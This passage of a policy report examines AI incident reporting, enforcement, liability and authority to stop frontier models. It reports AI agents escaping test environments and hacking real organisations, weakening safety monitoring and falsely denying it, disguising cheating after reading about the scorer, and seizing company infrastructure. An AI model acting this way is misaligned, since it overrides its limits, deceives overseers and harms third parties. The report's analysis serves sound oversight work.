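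After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside firm's test environment and gained access to real organisations' systems. These incidents probably fell outside California's law for the same reason as the Hugging Face break-in. Whether EU law required a report would again depend on the non-binding guidelines and on which models were on the market. Anthropic acted responsibly by searching, but a company that never searched would have had nothing to report under any of these laws. LawAI therefore proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

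Anthropic also disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and asked a defence official to design a process for this. No federal statute clearly backs this demand, and the guidance that three federal agencies published that month is voluntary.

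By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. On October 20 it described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported. That denial is closer to California's deception category than the visa forms are. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence. If the company believes that, it can reasonably conclude that it has no duty to report.

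### How much companies should report

GovAI wants mandatory reports to cover near misses, as well as events during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases. The public has learned of recent incidents from companies, victims, researchers and government testers, which GovAI takes as a sign that existing reporting laws don't reliably reveal them. Google, for example, waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

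A wider view of incidents would also help identify patterns that no single company can see. The UN panel's summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, notes that no organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all found that their models had broken into real systems during tests. If the first company to notice had been able to warn the others in confidence, the others might have checked their own tests sooner.

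*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) would go further and cover agents built on models that anyone can download. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. It is hard to decide who would report, since the person running a downloaded model may be the attacker. Requiring reports from companies that host or deploy agents in large numbers seems more practical.

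The main argument against broad reporting is that officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may miss the one that matters. METR and Redwood found falsified records in more than 96 transcripts, so a law that made each one reportable would have produced almost a hundred reports from one week of testing at one company. Companies also worry that a report could become evidence in a lawsuit, and California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in November. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's reporting template includes a statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but others can still use the facts in it. Companies will probably be less candid in their reports as a result, and engineers may stop writing down their suspicions if every note could end up in court.

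Overload is more a reason to sort reports by urgency than to collect fewer. LawAI proposes a list of observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, that a company would have to report whether or not they caused harm. The list would have covered the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents and Anthropic's four cases without requiring anyone to estimate catastrophic risk. Companies could report less serious near misses in periodic batches. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information.

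### What aviation does differently

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a confidential reporting system, then had NASA run it because pilots were reluctant to confess to their own regulator. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have sent NASA accounts of near misses and mistakes. NASA's staff remove the names, look for patterns and issue warnings. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and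 has a clean recent record.

Airlines must immediately notify a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, of accidents, and its investigators determine the cause. Aviation has different institutions for learning, investigation and enforcement, each with its own criteria for what should be reported. In California, reports go to a single emergency office, while the AI Office both receives reports and enforces the law.

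LawAI and GovAI both favour some form of safe harbour for companies that report. The comparison with aviation is weaker here because the FAA's promise protects individuals, who could lose their licences over an honest mistake. Promising the same to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would remove one of the few pressures on it to prevent incidents. A better version for AI would protect the engineer who reports a near miss, and give the company credit for prompt reporting without excusing the underlying failure. The FAA also has penalties to waive, whereas Fischer and Presta observe that AI companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack someone, so immunity would be worth much less to them.

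Another difference from aviation is that AI agents can read incident reports. The agents in OpenAI's test had read the published paper about the test, and they tried to disguise their cheating because of what they thought the paper revealed about the scorer. A public archive explaining how earlier agents escaped notice could help later ones do the same. NASA can publish its database for anyone to search, but an AI equivalent would probably have to share its most detailed findings only with developers and governments.

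## Penalties, investigations and lawsuits

European and American authorities have begun to find out what happened in the break-ins of 2026 and decide how to respond. So far they have mostly asked questions. The American lawsuits rely on consumer-protection and nuisance laws much older than frontier AI.

### What an enforcer can do

A regulator's enforcement powers may include demanding information, inspecting a model, ordering a correction, imposing a fine or suing, but few regulators have all of them. A regulator that can sue but not inspect, for example, has to build its case largely from what the company hands over.

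| | European Commission, under the AI Act | California attorney general | US Federal Trade Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes, and it can fine a company for a misleading answer | Yes, though a court may have to enforce the subpoena | Yes, though a court may have to enforce the demand |
| Inspect a model | Yes | No specific power | No specific power |
| Order a correction | Yes | Only through a court | After its own hearing, or through a court |
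| Fine | Yes, subject to review by the EU's courts | Only through a court | Only through a court, and rarely for a first offence |
| Sue | Not needed | Yes | Yes |

California's SB 53 gives the attorney general little new power beyond a fine. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the fine at $1 million per violation and ties the amount to the violation's severity. New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation but rises to $3 million for later ones.

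### Starting with persuasion

Ayres and Braithwaite, who proposed that regulators approve companies' own rules, also suggested an order for using enforcement powers, which they drew as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator persuades. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks a fine, then prosecutes, and at the top it takes away the company's licence. The regulator moves up when a company refuses to cooperate and back down when the company improves.

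Persuasion takes few resources, and many companies will fix a problem once someone points it out. Punishing them immediately can make them defensive and less willing to share information. But persuasion works partly because companies know that penalties may follow. Intermediate measures are also important, because a regulator that can only write letters or shut a company down will mostly write letters, and companies will realise this.

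Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that regulators often can't tell why a company broke a rule, and that starting at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid may be too slow when the danger is great. Both problems arise with frontier AI. The pyramid is meant to separate cooperative companies from defiant ones, but OpenAI missed the signs of the Hugging Face break-in apparently without defying anyone. A cooperative company that doesn't understand its own models may need a firm order as much as a defiant one.

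### The European Commission's questions

The Commission's approach so far looks a lot like the lower half of the pyramid. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that its supervision was very cooperative until August 2026. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to August 24, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

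*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on September 1 that it had sent the requests to more than 30 companies. Some requests concerned safety and others copyright. The Commission made them under Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets it set a deadline and fine companies that give incorrect or incomplete answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already sent the AI Office documents about their summer incidents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming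 harder to monitor.

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents, partly because the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never on sale. But OpenAI does provide other models in the EU. The Commission may therefore find it easier to punish OpenAI for a misleading answer than for the break-in.

The next step would be an evaluation under Article 92, which lets the Commission test a model if a company's answers are insufficient, without first proving a violation. The Commission can then order the company to reduce a risk. A Commission spokesman quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) said models could be recalled in extreme cases. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want the Commission to use all these powers, including fines.

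Three months of questions is not unreasonable for a new regulator dealing with a novel kind of incident. But the companies released several new models in that time, and more may come out during each further round of questions. If the November answers are as thin as the earlier documents, the Commission should evaluate the models instead of sending a third set of questions.

### American cases based on older laws

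No American federal law sets safety duties for frontier models, and there seems to have been no public enforcement action under SB 53 yet. American authorities have instead used laws that apply to nearly every business.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of its founding statute, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

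On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC presumably wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Twelve days later, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

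Even if the FTC wins, it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. A typical case ends with an order that binds the company for 20 years, and the FTC can seek a fine if the company breaks that order. The FTC can use such an order to turn a company's safety promise into an enforceable duty, but only after the company has broken the promise.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and attorneys general in eight more states, including Arizona and Iowa, filed coordinated suits on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. Most of the alleged harms are to ordinary users, such as encouragement of suicide or dangerous medical advice, but the suits also cite the Hugging Face incident. Iowa added a separate claim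 about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

In September Florida also asked a court to let OpenAI build new models only under outside supervision. The judge has not yet ruled. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The spokesperson also said that safety policies should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but a judgment or settlement does bind only the parties, whereas a statute would also apply to Google and Meta.

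### California against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page, neither of which is SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials sue to end a public nuisance, which is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public has a right to, such as clean air or safe streets.

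According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped them. The state argues that these assurances were misleading and that unsafe testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer.

California had clear reasons to choose these laws. The Hugging Face incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but SB 53 would punish this only if those policies were part of the company's published framework. The older laws also offer better remedies. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can fine OpenAI at most $2,500 per violation, but it can also order the company to change how it tests models, a remedy SB 53 does not mention.

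Losing a nuisance case can be expensive, because a court can make the defendant pay to remove the danger. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay California cities and counties $305 million to deal with lead paint in homes, after courts found that the paint was a public nuisance. Other courts have been more sceptical. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. OpenAI could also argue that a finished attack is not a continuing nuisance. California addresses this point in its complaint by listing later incidents and describing a continuing threat.

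California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. If that is true, a power like the Commission's to fine companies for incomplete answers would have helped California.

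During the investigation, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the complaint. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour. The two figures may measure different things, but they suggest that an official with a subpoena can learn about incidents that a company would not otherwise disclose.

### The nonprofits' attempt to stop development

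Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law and on the idea of a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the suit calls unlawful:

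- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- building AI that equals human intelligence, or superintelligence that exceeds it
- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that can slip out of its developers' control

The hacking claim has the clearest legal basis, because breaking into computers is already illegal. No California statute bans developing superintelligence, so the nonprofits have to persuade a judge that developing it is unfair or a nuisance. Their long quotations from the companies' leaders are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but knowing that a product may be dangerous is not in itself illegal.

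Private plaintiffs under this law must also show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it held that spending resources to counter an unlawful practice can be enough. A judge may still be reluctant to halt an industry under a general business law. The suit seems more likely to force the companies to answer questions under oath than to stop them.

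SB 53 would not have helped the nonprofits, since it gives private parties no right to sue, as the National Law Review notes.

### When a fine deters

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out a simple model of deterrence. A fine deters someone who weighs costs and benefits if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of having to pay the fine, *F* is its size and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule.

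A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue has promised in its framework to test a model for two more weeks, but releasing it immediately would bring in an extra $50 million in profit. If the developer breaks its promise, there is a one in five chance that a regulator discovers the breach and collects a fine.

SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million. With a 20% chance of being caught, the company would expect to pay at most $200,000, while releasing early would gain it $50 million. Even if the state were certain to catch it, the fine would be at most a fiftieth of that gain.

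The AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). For this company, 3% is $600 million. The expected fine is up to $120 million, which is more than the gain, and a one in ten chance of paying the maximum would still deter the company.

The difference is smaller for a company near SB 53's revenue threshold. If its revenue is $500 million, SB 53's $1 million cap equals 0.2% of revenue, while the AI Act's maximum would be €15 million. SB 53's fixed cap therefore has the least effect on the biggest developers, which tend to have the most capable models.

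These figures are maximums, and the Commission must make its fines proportionate to the gravity and duration of a violation. If the developer expected a fine of $60 million, a tenth of the maximum, the expected cost would be $12 million and the developer would release the model early. Companies can only guess how large the Commission's fines would be until it fines someone.

Lawmakers can also raise fines by setting them by the day. A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September would set fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that rate, the fine for a single violation would exceed SB 53's cap on the fifth day. Daily fines would work well against a company that leaves a safeguard off for a year, but the maximum for releasing a model two weeks early would be only $3.5 million.

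Curl and Rozenshtein's advice to favour detection over higher fines is probably right for Europe, but SB 53's fine is so low that even perfect detection might not deter a large developer. The state could allege several violations at once, but it would need more than 50 to outweigh the gain in this example. Companies also want to avoid bad publicity, legal costs and handing over embarrassing documents. SB 53 has to rely mainly on these deterrents, so California should raise the cap on fines or tie it to revenue.

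### Liability for harm

A company pays a fine to the state for breaking a rule, even if nobody was hurt. Under liability law, it pays its victims for the harm it caused, and a careless company must pay even if it followed every AI-specific rule. An advantage of liability is that nobody has to write a detailed rule in advance, because a developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to find the best precautions itself. But this works only if victims can prove their case and the developer can pay.

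Victims of a biological attack would find it hard to prove that an AI model caused their harm, because they would usually have to show that the attack would not have happened without it. The developer would reply that an attacker with a biology degree could have found the same information in journals. Experts disagree about how much current models help, and the attacker may be dead or unwilling to explain how they used the model. A hacking case is easier to prove, because logs can record what an AI agent did and the victim can add up the cost of repairs.

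The harm may also exceed what the company can pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 paper. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, so society would benefit from a precaution that costs $2 billion and removes the risk. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and it would save money by skipping the precaution.

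Insurance normally helps with this problem, because an insurer can pay more than its customer and may refuse to cover a reckless one. But in late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available to insurers in January 2026. The nonprofits' complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

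The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in 2024. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk the company took. The company would then pay for that risk while it still had the money. The Hugging Face break-in seems to be the kind of case Weil had in mind. But a jury would have to estimate how close a hacking incident came to disaster, and even the companies' own scientists can't agree on such estimates.

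Nuclear liability law is another model for AI. Since 1957 American law has required reactor operators to carry insurance, and operators must now also pay into a common fund after a serious accident. The insurance and the fund would together provide about $16 billion. In exchange, the law caps the industry's liability. A similar fund for AI would guarantee victims some money and give each developer a reason to worry about the others' safety. But a cap low enough for insurers to accept would leave the worst outcomes mostly uncovered.

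### A rule with a weak enforcer

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023, but it has not enforced this reasonable rule properly. The law covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants. They must have an independent auditor check each tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Fines are up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a new violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe more than $500,000.

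Lucas Wright and colleagues studied the law's early effects in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, and record whether each had posted an audit or a notice. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others could decide for themselves that their tool was not covered, because the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. An employer whose audit found bias would also have a reason not to publish it, since the results could help rejected applicants sue for discrimination.

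In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for the law, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied mostly on complaints, and had received two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

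The fines were probably large enough to worry many employers, but the chance of having to pay one was close to zero. Complaints are a poor way to detect this kind of violation, because rejected applicants rarely know that software screened them.

SB 53 shares one of these weaknesses, since outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is following its own framework. But the law covers only a few famous companies, so a missing document would quickly attract attention, though a missing safety test might not.

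### Staff and money

The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, who also work on research and industrial policy. This is a small team to read detailed answers from more than 30 companies, let alone evaluate their models. That year the chair of the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer law across most of the American economy, told Congress that he planned to cut the agency's staff from about 1,300 to 1,100.

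Enforcers need the right people as well as more money. They need lawyers who can win a case against a company worth more than $1 trillion, and engineers who can tell whether the company's answers make sense. AI companies pay such engineers far more than governments do. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, and has opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and reports from companies that build on others' models. These channels should help it choose what to investigate if its staff read the messages.

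AI companies could pay for their own supervision. The EU already charges the largest online platforms an annual fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, to cover the cost of enforcing its Digital Services Act. The AI Act has no such fee, and adding one would let the AI Office grow with the industry without competing for money from the EU's general budget. The law would have to fix the amount in advance so that a company could not use its payments to influence the regulator.

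## The authority to block or stop a model

Stop authority is the power of an identifiable person or body to block a model's release or halt its training or use. It can be used before anything goes wrong, whereas fines and lawsuits usually follow harm. California's SB 53 requires plans and reports but gives no official this power, and Public Citizen and its allies had to ask a court to stop the companies.

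People who want someone to be able to "stop a model" may have quite different powers in mind.

| Power | What its holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend that a company wait, which the company may ignore | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
| Delay | Hold up a release for a fixed time | The 21 days in Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act |
| Refuse release | Keep a model off the market until it meets a standard | Dario Amodei's proposal of June 2026 |
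| Withdraw | Take a model away from people who already use it | The European Commission's power under the AI Act |
| Halt internal use | Stop a company from training or running a model in-house | OpenAI's own decision to shut down the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in |

Warner's bill could delay a model's release but would not give the National Security Agency the power to block it. The law firm King & Spalding explains that developers would have to give the agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. They would not need the agency's approval or have to fix any problems it found.

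The powers also differ in the harm they cause. Blocking a release deprives the company of future sales, while withdrawing a model disrupts customers who have built products on it. Halting internal use affects no customers, but it may hurt the company most, because its researchers use the model to build the next one.

### When a stop is real

Formal power to stop a model may not work in an emergency. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to answer three questions publicly. Who inside the company can stop a model, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead? Who outside the company checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A proper answer names a person, gives a date and a number that outsiders can measure, and describes a way of stopping the model that someone has used or has tested under independent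 observation. A company that has never stopped anything can still give a proper answer by admitting it.

Naming the person who can stop a model matters because employees who see a problem may otherwise assume that the decision belongs to someone else. OpenAI, for example, began defining who may stop a test only after the Hugging Face break-in. A rehearsal would be fairly simple. The responsible person would order a large agent test to stop on a day the staff don't expect, and an outsider would measure how long the agents kept running. In July, OpenAI's responders took hours just to begin a shutdown.

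For outside review, Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish an evaluator, who can look and warn, from a supervisor, who can also act. Bank supervisors do not depend on a bank's willingness to pay them, and they can go from asking questions to ordering a product frozen. The equivalent at an AI company would be an independent team, paid from a common fund, that could halt a short list of activities: training runs above a certain size, releases above a certain level of capability, and agents operating outside a closed test environment.

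This arrangement could start as a contract, without waiting for a law. The obvious weakness is that a company can leave a contract when a stop becomes expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede this and expect legislation to follow. They also point out that a supervisor may not use its powers. The Swiss financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. (Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have an interest in the remedy.)

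### Who can say no inside a company

Executives make most decisions about whether to release a model. A safety officer may have to sign off, but one who reports to the chief executive may soon lose the job after refusing. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" together. They had to inform the board before going ahead but did not need its consent.

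A board has the legal power to order executives to hold a model back and to dismiss them if they refuse, but that power is hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The dispute was about the board's trust in Altman, not a particular model, but a board that tried to stop a popular product might meet the same resistance. OpenAI has since agreed with Delaware's attorney general that a safety committee of its foundation's board can halt a release. The committee should tell the public whether it has ever used this power or rehearsed using it.

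Anthropic's structure is designed to protect its board from investors. Fortune described the details after the company filed for its stock market listing in October 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold shares in the company. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Public shareholders have almost no control, so they would struggle to punish directors who delayed a profitable model.

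The trust works slowly and indirectly. It can choose directors who take safety seriously, and those directors can overrule or replace the chief executive, but electing directors is different from ordering a model offline at short notice. The trust's power has no end date, although the filing allows for amendments. The founders' control is also a guardrail only to the extent that their judgement is good. The arrangement makes it easier for Anthropic to stop but doesn't oblige anyone there to do so. The delays Anthropic announced in November are probably the best evidence that someone there can say no.

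Employees may have more influence than these documents suggest. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work. In September he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

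These opinions matter because the people who know the models best are doubting their own employers' products, though outsiders can't examine the models to check the claims. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI showed that staff could reverse a board decision if nearly all of them agreed. They could presumably force a pause in the same way, though they would risk their jobs and a great deal of money in shares.

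### Four designs for a public power

Amodei's June essay proposes regulating AI models above a threshold of computing power much as the United States regulates aircraft. The FAA must approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it, and it can ground the aircraft later.

1. A qualified outside body tests the model for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.
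2. The government considers the results and decides whether the risk is unacceptable.
3. If it is, the government can block the release or reverse it.

The testers could be officials or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei would limit the power to these four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Aviation also shows how testing can fail. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the FAA let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

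*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by a California state agency with help from outside experts, appeared on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI developers and require independent tests throughout training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input.

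Opinion in California has changed quickly. In June 2025, Newsom's earlier working group avoided a shutdown requirement, according to a summary on Slashdot. The new recommendations have no legal force yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

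Legislators should change the definition of self-improvement before they rely on it. A company could avoid a cap on research "without human input" by having one engineer approve each step, even if the engineer understood very little of the work. A better trigger would be the share of research that AI performs, or how much AI speeds up the research. The recommended transparency about automated research would help the state measure these.

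Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner want an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that they and Senator Andy Kim tried to force a vote on the bill, which would require companies to share new models with the government before releasing them. That would give the board information and some time, but a company that has to share a model doesn't necessarily have to wait for permission. A separate draft by senators of both parties would, however, give the federal government the power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

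DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes a narrower approach that two House members, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed after the Hugging Face break-in. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the federal cybersecurity agency order companies to build in the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. A commentary in CyberScoop objects that the problem is not so simple. OpenAI's agents took over some of the company's own infrastructure, and agents that can do that might also disable a switch. Even so, a company should not run a model it can't switch off.

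The European Commission is the only one of these authorities that already has an AI-specific power to stop a model. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. Before making a request, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any promises the provider offers binding. The Commission has not yet used Article 93.

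### A model that never goes on sale, and one that anyone can download

Two kinds of model are particularly hard to stop: those that a company uses only in-house, and those whose weights are already public, so that thousands of people may have copies.

| Design | Model used only inside the company | Weights already public |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposal | Doubtful, because the power concerns deployment | Too late, though it could have blocked publication |
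| California's report | Yes, through standards for training, the shutdown order and the cap | The state could shut down the developer's copies, but not everyone else's |
| AI Safety Board bill | The duty to share applies before public release | The board would have seen the model before publication |
| EU AI Act | Doubtful, because the Act mainly covers models on the market | The developer could stop distributing it, but could not retrieve copies |
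| Rosenbacke and colleagues' supervisor | Yes, if the company signs the contract | No, because there is no company to sit inside |

Authority over internal use is more urgent than authority over release. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so a power that applied only at release would not have covered the most serious known incident of 2026. Such a power could even make things worse, because a company that expects to fail a release test can keep its model in-house and use it for research. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating this option. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

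Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups therefore asked Senate leaders in September to require more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. They are right, but it is unclear when internal use begins, because staff start experimenting with a model while it is still in training. The supervisor's list from Rosenbacke and colleagues suggests a workable rule: ignore small experiments, and require permission before agents can act outside a closed environment.

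Authorities can effectively block a model with public weights only before the weights are published. A withdrawal order can remove the official download page, but people who already have the files can keep running the model. Authorities would then have to rely on other measures, such as having hosting companies act against the model and having firms that sell synthetic DNA screen orders. The government's power to block a model should therefore be strictest just before a developer publishes the weights, and the tests at that stage should include versions deliberately trained to be dangerous, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did.

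### How the United States blocked two Anthropic models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical effect "a global kill switch".

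Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which worried the government. David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the company refused. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that an official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaw as minor. The model had identified some software vulnerabilities and written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

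The order's legal basis was questionable. The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a company to have a licence for certain exports. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in particular countries, including China and Russia, but covered foreigners from every country.

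It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count. But someone who uses Fable receives its answers and never sees its weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules exempt ordinary compiled software from the provision on releases to foreigners, even though people can sometimes reverse-engineer it. Rozenshtein, however, thought the legal framework plausible on its face, partly because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23.

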